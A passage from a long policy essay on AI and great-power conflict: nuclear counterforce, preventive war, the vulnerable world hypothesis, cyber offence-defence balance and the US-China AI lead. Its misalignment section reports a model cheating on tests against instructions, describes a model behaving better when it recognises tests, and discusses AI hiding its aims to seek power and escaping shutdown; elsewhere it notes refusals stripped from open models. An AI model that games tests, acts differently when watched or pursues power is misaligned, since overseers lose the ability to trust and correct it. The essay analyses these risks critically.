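The history of second-strike forces is less reassuring. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. According to *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, US intelligence had important successes against both submarines and mobile missiles, and second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts admit. Winter-Levy accepts much of this but adds that the United States never came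 close enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, and AI is much better suited to looking for these, because satellites already collect more images than analysts can examine. An attacker doesn't need a truck's exact position, because it can bombard the whole area where the truck might be with nuclear warheads. Narrowing that area reduces the number of warheads needed. But governments can protect their launchers cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building dummy trucks, digging tunnels, and moving the real launchers at night or under cloud.

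Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the attacker could avoid most of this search by striking without warning in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison and only a few submarines at sea. Nearly all their weapons are then in known places. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the situation and order a reply. This weakness comes from how the two countries now deploy their forces, and they could largely fix it without advanced technology by keeping more submarines at sea and more launchers on the move.

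Pimpale expects even a good surprise attack to miss some weapons, so the plan depends on missile defence. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. Fired at separate warheads, they would stop about 24. Pimpale thinks an adequate defence would take thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit, and that AI could cut costs enough to fit them into a superpower's normal defence budget. Costs today are much higher, with Winter-Levy citing a possible $3.5 trillion over twenty years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

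Aschenbrenner is encouraged by an Iranian attack on Israel in which, by his account, Israel and its allies intercepted 99% of 300 missiles. Winter-Levy warns against a similar comparison with Israel's Iron Dome, which protects small areas from small rockets. Long-range missiles arrive at about twenty times the speed of sound, with decoys that cost much less than the interceptors used on them. Intercepting 99% would also be inadequate against nuclear weapons, because ten of every thousand warheads would get through. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon asks why a state that can't keep out smuggled drugs could keep out small nuclear devices.

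The command system looks like the best target for AI, since attacking it partly involves hacking. Governments isolate much of it from outside networks, but isolation can fail, as when the Stuxnet virus reached computers that had no internet connection. Pimpale also finds communications with submarines vulnerable. The large transmitters on land are easy to hit, and the aircraft that would replace them broadcast at roughly a tenth of the power, so an enemy could jam their signals.

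Cutting communications mostly delays retaliation, though, because the missiles are still there and the attacker has to destroy them before someone restores contact. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to make sure it would retaliate even if its leaders were dead. The attacker also can't safely test its malware on the real network, because a test that was detected could look like the start of a nuclear war.

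Nobody can rehearse destroying all of a country's missile silos, trucks and submarines at once. Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the probability of success for thousands of uncertain steps that no one has ever performed together. Edward Geist, a researcher at the think tank RAND, argues that combining the sensor data may be a problem no computer could solve in time. Winter-Levy is not sure about that, but the case against a disarming strike doesn't depend on it, because a president would still have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons relying on an untested system.

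How reliable the system has to be depends partly on politics. Most academic theorists think destroying 90% of an enemy's arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. US policy has long been to limit the damage as far as possible, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Leaders who hold that view, and who are already at war or expect to be, might attempt a strike even if it were far from certain to destroy the whole arsenal.

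Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to build all this, and thinks its better AI would let it answer countermeasures faster than the defender could produce them. But the plan depends on surprise and also requires a vast shield in orbit. Pimpale suggests disguising weapons as ordinary satellites, which might work for a few of them but would be much harder with a hundred thousand interceptors. A government that saw them going up would disperse its submarines and trucks.

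Software is easier to hide. If an AI suddenly became much better at interpreting existing satellite and sonar data, a rival would have nothing to photograph. Winter-Levy thinks this could open dangerous windows in which the attacker's abilities improve faster than the defender adapts. A very fast intelligence explosion would make such windows more likely, but the leader would still have to test the new methods, trust them and have enough weapons in position to use them. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive is therefore much less convincing when the rival is a nuclear power. A lead of several years would be dangerous, though, if it were in a field where the other side had noticed nothing.

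The countermeasures bring their own risks. Trucks that drive faster have more accidents, and a government that fears losing contact with its forces may let lower-ranking officers decide when to fire. Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are already upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence.

### Why a declining state might attack now

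A state that is falling behind can have a motive for war even if nobody plans to attack it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that because war is destructive, there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Sometimes they can't reach it because no one can enforce it. A rising state may sincerely promise to stay restrained, but once it is stronger it will have reason to ask for more. Its rival knows this and may decide to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

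Fearon interprets the Gulf War this way too. An Iraq that controlled most of the Gulf's oil would have had great bargaining power over the United States, even though it was never going to invade. In general, he argues, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later.

A small example shows how large the temptation can be. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's. The whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. The declining state has an even chance of winning a war now and a one in ten chance from next year on, and the winner keeps everything. If a war costs the declining state c, then fighting now is worth

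0.5 × 10 − c = 5 − c.

Splitting the stake equally for ever would give each side 5 with no war, and both would prefer that. But next year the declining state could only threaten a war worth 0.1 × 10 − c, or 1 − c to it. If c is more than 1, the threat is empty and the rising state can take everything from then on. All it can offer now to buy peace is the whole of this year's stake, which is worth 1. So war pays if 5 − c is greater than 1, that is, unless it costs the declining state more than about 4. (Fearon's own formula would put the limit at 31, because it allows the stronger state's later demands to exceed the whole stake.)

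Whether war is worthwhile depends on how fast power shifts. If the declining state's chance of winning slipped only from 50% to 45% by next year, the rising state could make up the whole loss out of this year's stake, and war would never be worthwhile. Even the full fall to 10% could pass peacefully at five points a year. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of war, all involving large, rapid shifts in power. An intelligence explosion could bring such a shift, and *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War?* concludes from Fearon's argument that the approach of superintelligence carries a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

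Nuclear retaliation changes the result by raising c. Suppose it would inflict a loss of 100 on the attacker, ten times the value of everything in dispute. A 5% chance of retaliation then adds an expected loss of 5 to c, which is enough by itself to make attacking a mistake. The rising state can therefore deter an attack even with a vulnerable arsenal, as long as its rival can't be almost certain of destroying it.

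The declining state's own nuclear arsenal also helps, because it limits what the stronger side can demand later. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A country fighting for its survival will usually accept more risk than one seeking a concession. If the declining state's weapons can survive an attack, falling behind in AI doesn't leave it at the leading state's mercy, so it has less reason to fight now.

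This protection is weaker when leaders believe more is at stake, because the limit of 4 is 40% of the total and grows in proportion to it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect to lose its government or its standing as a great power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Leaders who believed that would accept a great deal of damage to prevent it. The protection also works poorly against small attacks. Nobody would expect a nuclear reply to a cyberattack that slowed a data centre, which is why some writers hope to use sabotage as a deterrent.

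A first-strike advantage can also rule out a peaceful settlement. Suppose one side would win 80% of the time if it attacked first and 20% if it waited for the other to attack. If the stake is worth 10, attacking first raises that side's expected winnings from 2 to 8, a gain of 6. If the two sides' combined losses from fighting are less than 6, no division of the stake can satisfy both, because at least one would always do better by attacking. Fearon doubts that leaders have often faced such a stark choice. Even in 1914, when European leaders thought that striking first would help them greatly, the perceived advantage mainly made an existing quarrel harder to settle.

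There are other reasons not to treat preventive war as the natural outcome. In the late 1940s the United States knew it would soon lose its nuclear monopoly, and some senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union first. It never did, and Pimpale quotes Eisenhower's objection to such a war: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Fuerst argues in a dissertation on power shifts that scholars overrate the danger, because rising states have strong incentives to reassure their rivals and often succeed. In Fearon's model, reassurance can work if the rising state can hand over part of what makes it strong, instead of only promising to behave. With AI, that might mean sharing models or compute, which would be more believable than a promise but riskier for the rising state, since the recipient could use them to catch up.

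China might also decide not to attack American laboratories because it could benefit from their research. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst who contributed to the work by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China's leaders could let the United States pay for the research, steal the results and hope to put them to better use.

### Fear of an advantage that does not exist

A government that wrongly believes its rival is about to use AI to neutralise its nuclear weapons has the same motive to attack as if the belief were true. Mueller argues that what governments expect from AI matters more for stability than how close anyone is to AGI. Fearon's argument that a disarming strike would fail is therefore only partly reassuring, because it can prevent a war only if the governments involved believe it, including the one that expects to be the target.

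Judging a rival's AI is very hard. Rendall and colleagues note that governments can count missiles and aircraft but have no comparable way to measure AI capability, so two countries could each go to war expecting to win. One of them might not know that the other had already broken into its computers. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could estimate the company's research speed-up only roughly, and a foreign intelligence service would have much less information.

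A government that has a military advantage may be unable to prove it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked immediately. As Fearon points out, they could not both be right. Japan knew much more about the two armies, but it couldn't share that knowledge without spoiling its plan of attack, and Russia would have had little reason to believe it anyway. Similarly, a secret way into a rival's command network could help a state win a war but would do little to prevent one, because the rival would close the gap as soon as it learned of it.

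Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection on the AGI race, concludes that the uncertain period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, and that a faster and more open race could make the world safer by shortening that period. Miles Brundage, in the next chapter, thinks speed itself is the danger because it makes companies and governments cut corners. Kreps is right that ambiguity makes miscalculation more likely, but her remedy depends more on openness than on speed. Countries that believe they are racing for military dominance have strong reasons to hide what they can do, and a faster race in secret would only leave less time to correct mistakes.

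Time is also likely to run short in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues expect competition to speed up the automation of warfare, and worry that a weaker nuclear power might hand launch decisions to AI so that it could still retaliate. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. But according to the Irregular Warfare Center, the United States, China and Russia are quickly adding AI to their nuclear systems and have not agreed on what human control means in practice. If an AI warned of an attack two minutes before the missiles landed, a president would nominally be in charge but have almost no chance to check the warning.

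A government that fears losing its deterrent can prepare to fire sooner or make its forces harder to destroy. Preparing to fire sooner makes false alarms more dangerous, and there have already been several. Submarines that can survive an attack give leaders time to find out whether a warning is real.

### Taiwan and the supply of chips

These pressures are most likely to meet in Taiwan. China claims the island, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes much of the world's advanced AI hardware for American firms such as Nvidia. Aschenbrenner compares the situation to a hypothetical 1960 in which most of the world's uranium was in Berlin.

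Taiwan would be a dangerous subject of dispute even without its chip factories, but they add a commitment problem. Fearon describes how this problem arises when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns thought he would use them to press for more. The losses in the war that followed far exceeded the value of the islands. Any concession that gave China control over Taiwan's chip production would likewise strengthen China in every later dispute about AI, so Washington would find it harder to accept a compromise that might otherwise look tolerable.

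Taiwan's chip factories also give China a possible reason to attack if it is losing the AI race. China would not have to capture them intact, because a war that stopped production could hurt the United States more. US export controls have already pushed China to make its own chips, while American companies still rely heavily on Taiwan. But existing data centres would keep running, so losing Taiwan would slow the growth of American compute without shrinking it. If AI were by then improving mainly through better software, the attack might come too late to close the gap.

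AI could make such a war look easier to win. Fearon thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific in the first stage of an invasion, and those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. In the longer run he expects AI to favour the defender, because better sensors can detect an invader crossing open ground or, in this case, open sea. The dangerous period would be when one side had the new targeting systems and the other had not yet moved its aircraft, hidden its launchers or built systems of its own. Nuclear weapons would not necessarily prevent such a war. They make it very dangerous to conquer a nuclear power, but each side could persuade itself that the other would not risk its own cities over an island.

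## Cheap means of mass destruction and AI outside human control

Deterrence works on governments because they have something to lose. It does little against a small group that wants mass death and doesn't expect to survive, and nobody knows whether it would work on an AI. So even if the great powers never fight, a weapon of mass destruction could still become cheap enough for almost anyone to make, or AI could escape human control.

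### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to release atomic energy, by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Secrecy would have failed, because other physicists would have found it too, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass, metal and batteries. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom calls this luck, since nobody knew beforehand how hard it would be to make a bomb.

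Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, the police can't reliably stop small groups from carrying out secret crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, so many act selfishly and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

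He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would commit mass murder whatever the punishment. The danger they pose depends on the weapon. If five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

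Persuading half of these would-be killers to change their minds would do little to prevent disaster. Devastating the world with a future weapon might take only one of them, or as many as a hundred thousand. If the number needed is equally likely to fall within each power of ten in that range, halving the number of would-be killers prevents disaster in only about 6% of cases, because the range spans five powers of ten and a factor of two covers just 0.3 of one. Bostrom estimates 5% to 10%.

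Bostrom's general remedy is much stronger policing within countries and much stronger cooperation between them. At the extreme, everyone would wear a camera and microphone around the neck, and AI would check the recordings for signs of an attack. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides because he considers them well known, but they are severe. A government could also use such a system to find and stop all its opponents, which could produce a permanent tyranny.

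Narrower measures are therefore worth trying first. Bostrom suggests, for example, having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. He also points out that a vulnerability can close once protection becomes affordable. Much then depends on whether AI produces the protection before the weapon.

### Why obedient AI can still be dangerous

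AI alignment is the work of making AI do what people intend. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that alignment would leave much of the danger in place. He imagines a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Aum Shinrikyo, a real doomsday cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons and killed dozens of people. AI could give the next such group the competence that Aum lacked.

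A well-aligned AI would refuse the request. But Nielsen expects armies and some open-source groups to want AI that answers any question, and they can use the same training methods to build it. Others can remove the refusals from an existing model. Nielsen reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model so that it gave far more help with pandemic agents. Some developers put little effort into refusals. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks that testers gave it.

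Nielsen thinks this situation is hard to avoid, because useful and dangerous knowledge are closely related. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and modern medicine, but it also contributed to nuclear weapons. An AI that understands the world deeply will be good at both useful and dangerous work, and people will never fully agree on which answers it should withhold.

Nielsen goes further and argues that alignment research may increase the danger. Training models on human feedback began as an alignment technique. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become a huge commercial success, which helped set off the race to build more powerful AI. He believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

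Nielsen is right that alignment does not prevent misuse. His claim that it does net harm is much less certain, because companies would have wanted chatbots that follow instructions anyway, and anyone defending against AI-assisted attacks will need AI they can trust. He would prefer more work on institutions and defences outside the AI companies, but admits he doesn't see a complete path to success.

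The reply he takes most seriously is that society usually deals with new dangers as they appear. Biologists recently did so with mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. Many of the scientists working towards them publicly gave up the research and explained the danger. Such restraint can work while only a few laboratories have the skill, but AI would give the skill to many more people, and safety would then depend on having a good defence.

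### How the balance changes with investment

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. AI could greatly increase the effort both sides put in, and *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines who gains when that happens. One of its models concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not.

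Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and fixes D, each searching at random. The share that the defender misses is (N − D)/N, so the expected number of zero-days is

S = A(N − D)/N.

If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 zero-days, because the two sides have mostly found different flaws. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the number drops to 9, and at 100 it is zero. Equal growth in effort therefore helps the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and helps the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in land invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps in its line but a large enough one can cover the whole front.

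The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that programmers add no new flaws. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. But if companies use AI to write far more software, new flaws may appear faster than anyone can find them. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes another way the defender's advantage could shrink. In its model, the attacker's AI can reduce the protection that the defender's AI provides, so the more a defender relies on AI, the more an attacker gains by improving its own AI.

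*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the long-run advantage of defenders assumes that companies will invest in defence. Large technology companies probably will, but a small hospital running old software may not, and its current defences will then face much better attackers.

Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, is the best example so far of a defender getting past the halfway point. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, and gave access only to selected organisations. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and its engineers' improved methods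 for directing them and filtering out false alarms. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

That may be true of Firefox, which has a skilled security team and can send updates directly to its users. But the outcome in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model depends on how many flaws remain, which the number of fixes doesn't show.

### The defenders' window

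Mozilla benefited from having the model before most attackers had anything comparable. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, calls this period a "defenders window" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). It begins when defenders get a new capability and ends when that capability becomes widely available. In the example with 100 flaws, a defender who finds 90 before the attacker finds 50 leaves the attacker with 5 zero-days instead of 25.

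The window usually ends when a developer releases a comparable open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Users can then remove its safeguards and run it where nobody is watching, and the developer can't take it back. Estimates of the delay in late 2026 depend on the ability measured:

- For general ability, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed model on 3 December. It had been 64 days behind on its release a month earlier.
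- For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October.

In the summer, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found open models four to seven months behind the best models at hacking, using different tests and an earlier open model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a lag of 5.7 months, measured by how long an attack task would take a human expert. The length of task the best models can manage has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so by that measure open models can handle attacks about half as long as the best models can.

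These figures may be too high or too low for planning. Raschka counts from a closed model's public release, but companies may have had equally good private models earlier. Releasing a model openly also doesn't mean everyone can run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports that one recommended set-up for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips. But criminals can rent chips, and smaller models are catching up. *a year to fix security* argues that almost anyone with some savings can now run GLM-5.3 Flash, which needs very little human help to carry out attacks. If someone stole a closed model's weights, the window would end immediately.

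The delay before an open-weight model nearly matches a restricted one can be short, as it was with Mythos on one test. Less than six months after the restricted release, Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks. The open-weight GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. This was only one benchmark, and Epoch's broader measure shows a longer delay. GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, waited two weeks before publishing the weights, for safety tests with vetted partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Restricting Mythos gave defenders some months to prepare, and the value of the restriction depends on how many of them used that time.

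Even a defender who finds a flaw first has to get the repair to users. Mozilla develops Firefox in the open, so attackers can study a repair before users receive it. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Defenders who find flaws months before attackers would can therefore have only days to deliver the repairs.

Faster repair also helps after an attack succeeds. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares spending on finding flaws with spending on responding to break-ins. Finding flaws makes break-ins less likely but doesn't shorten them, while a faster response makes long break-ins rarer, even when attacking remains profitable. Organisations that can't find every flaw could therefore still limit the damage by responding faster.

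### Why biology is harder to defend

A software patch costs almost nothing to copy, and millions of computers can install it overnight. Protecting people from a new disease takes much longer. In January 2020 Moderna designed its covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Factories also had to produce the doses, and health workers had to inject them. Using AI to speed up the design would have saved only days, but AI might shorten future trials and improve the factories.

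Having the better AI may not help enough either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model for predicting proteins might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed by a somewhat weaker model. It adds that when AI approaches the limit of what is possible in a field, the leader's advantage disappears and only the underlying balance between attack and defence matters. That balance could favour defenders in software, because they might eventually find nearly all the flaws, but it might favour attackers in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that suggests offence already has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it, though one study is thin evidence for such an important claim.

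Garfinkel and Dafoe's model helps explain the difference. More investment eventually favours defenders if they can cover every point an attacker might use. In a pandemic, that means protecting most people before the disease reaches them. Good masks and clean indoor air could do this even against an unknown pathogen, but someone has to make the masks and install the air-cleaning equipment beforehand. Six months is enough time to repair a great deal of software, but far too little to refit the world's buildings.

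To turn a design into a weapon, attackers also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and governments can make some of these harder to get. Lehane says OpenAI supports a California bill that would require companies that sell synthetic genes or make small synthesis machines to follow federal screening standards. A determined group could order from a country with weaker rules, so screening works much better if most suppliers take part. Screening still gives defenders a way to stop an attack before release, which is especially important when treatment afterwards is slow.

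### AI that pursues unintended aims

Defenders who rely on AI have to be able to trust it. Lehane describes misalignment as a model pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries, which it can do without being conscious or malicious. Misalignment can arise because developers shape a model's aims indirectly, by rewarding results in training, and the model may learn to get those results in ways they did not want.

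Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a small example of a model breaking rules. In tests, the security company Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code that it had memorised, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. If developers reward such answers in training, they may teach the model to break more rules. GLM-5.3 also refused none of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks and completed three at least once.

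The argument that AI might do something much worse than cheat on a test, such as try to take over the world, is that almost any long-term aim is easier to achieve with more money and computers, and without people interfering. A very capable AI with the wrong aim might therefore hide its intentions and try to gain power. Amodei rejects the claim that this must happen, but it could be a serious risk without being inevitable. Nielsen expects businesses and governments to depend on the system by then, so people might not be able to switch it off.

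Faster AI development makes such a fault harder to catch. Suppose researchers need six months to find and fix it. If a new generation of AI arrives every two years, they can finish before the next one. If a new generation arrives every two months, three more will have arrived by the time they finish, and the faulty model may have helped to build all three. People will also be checking more work that they don't fully understand. They could use AI to check it, but the checking model might have the same fault.

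Tests are less useful if a model can recognise them, because good results become harder to interpret. Recognising a test does not prove that the model would behave worse outside it. But a model might, for example, break rules 10% of the time when it believes a situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognised nine tests in ten, its developers would measure a rate of 1%. If it recognised 99 in 100 and otherwise behaved the same, they would measure 0.1%, and the model would appear ten times safer.

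Lehane writes that OpenAI required an alignment evaluation of its Astra model before wider use within the company, and that it monitors everything the model does, including its reasoning. He also promises that OpenAI will slow down or stop when it can't make a system safe enough. These precautions are sensible, but an evaluation can miss problems its tests don't cover, and OpenAI would find it hardest to keep its promise to stop when a rival is close behind.

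Bostrom uses nuclear history to show how a careful developer might go ahead despite a risk of catastrophe. Before the first atomic test, scientists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. In 1954, scientists expected another bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked part of the fuel. Bostrom asks what the wartime scientists would have done if they had found a 1% chance of destroying all life and needed another ten years to rule it out. They might have accepted the risk for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. AI developers could face a similar choice without any calculation nearly as good as the physicists' was.

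### Why one safe system is not enough

A developer who solves alignment makes only its own AI safe. That AI could help people defend themselves, but it would not automatically stop others from building unsafe ones. If ten developers each build a system with an independent 5% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 40%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of superintelligence, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the first group with a powerful and controllable AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act". This is an action large enough to prevent everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He did not recommend this and meant it only to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would need. Yudkowsky doubted that any weak, obviously safe AI could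 do enough, so the group would have to trust a very powerful system almost from the start.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that planning such an act is itself dangerous. A company that intends to impose its will on everyone gives its rivals reason to race and governments reason to stop it, possibly by force. It would also have to trust its own judgement on a decision affecting the whole world. Critch preferred that many institutions share the work of preventing unsafe AI.

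Critch's objection is strong against a secret plan by one company, but Yudkowsky was right that someone has to prevent the unsafe projects. Governments could do this openly by controlling access to large amounts of compute. They would need to act before open-weight models could cause a catastrophe, and other powerful states would have to agree or be unable to refuse.

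## Winning a lead and then offering rivals a settlement

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States and its allies gain enough of a lead that other states can't refuse a settlement, and then offer them one. First, American AI companies lock down their model weights and research secrets, which in 2024 he thought China could steal almost at will. The United States and its allies then build a lead of about two years, with the government directing the work. They use part of the lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion or moving much of their compute to alignment research.

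In Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States offers China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. It promises not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. Aschenbrenner wants to make the offer at that point partly to head off a last-ditch attack on Western projects. He dismisses the idea of a treaty before then as too easy to break.

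In this plan, the leader uses its lead both to make time for safety work and to persuade rivals to settle. Each month it uses for safety work shortens the lead it can bargain with by a month.

### What a lead is worth

A country with a two-year lead can pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead. If its lead is two months, the same pause leaves it four months behind.

Faster progress makes a short lead more powerful. If AI research runs at ten times its ordinary speed, a rival two months behind is missing what would once have taken 20 months to develop. This is why Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive. But the rival still needs only two months to reach the leader's present level, so a two-month pause uses up the whole lead. A six-month pause would put the former leader four months behind, or 40 months at the old pace. AI systems might do far more safety research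 in a given month, if their developers could trust the results, but legislators and allied governments would get no extra time.

Theft can remove most of a lead overnight. If a rival copies the best model's weights, a two-year lead shrinks to the few weeks the rival needs to get the model running. If the stolen model is instead six months old, the lead is about six months, and a six-month pause would use all of it. If there is an even chance that the best model has already been stolen without anyone noticing, the average lead is about a year, but the leader actually has either two years or almost nothing and doesn't know which.

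After a theft, the leader may still have more chips and be able to run more copies of the same model. Aschenbrenner worries that the thief would skip the precautions and overtake the leader anyway. He thinks stealing research ideas could also be enough, because a one-hour call could convey the most important ones to engineers who already know how to train large models.

Security good enough to prevent this is a long way off. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a five-level security scale. A company at the top level could withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to get them to four or five.

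### The American lead in late 2026

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that American models are about 6.5 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*. The United States has about 16 times as much compute for training, which by the institute's analysis should give it a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover roughly half of that through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. (China's government rejects American accusations about this.)

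A six-month pause would therefore leave the United States about two weeks ahead, or seven months ahead if its companies could stop distillation completely. The true lead could be longer than estimated, because companies may have better models that they haven't released. To match Aschenbrenner's two years, it would have to be almost four times the current estimate.

Getting a two-year lead through more chips alone would be expensive. A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. If that rate held, a two-year lead would take about 170 times China's training compute, even with no distillation. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that protecting the models might add more to the lead than building data centres would.

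The American advantage in hardware is nonetheless very large. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment and other evidence to estimate that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch expects this to reach 141,000 by early 2028. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee has about 14 times Horinger's current computing power.

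Aschenbrenner expected electricity and construction to limit the largest data centres, and thought that China might outbuild the United States. China has the electricity, but it lacks the chips. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Together, these advantages would leave Huawei producing about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Smuggling in ten times its domestic memory supply would raise that to only about 11%.

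Besides Huawei's chips, China also uses American-designed ones. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports the Institute for Progress's forecast that the compute available to China will grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% of it coming from American-designed chips, some of them rented in other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Much of the future lead therefore depends on what the United States decides to sell.

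It is harder to say how large a lead would be enough. In another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the US would need to be. Nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead is always better. Qian attributes this to anxiety about China, which persists despite a lead on benchmarks because people then worry about Chinese factories or power stations instead. A government that anxious could have a two-year lead and still not feel able to slow down by six months.

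### How a lead buys safety, in theory

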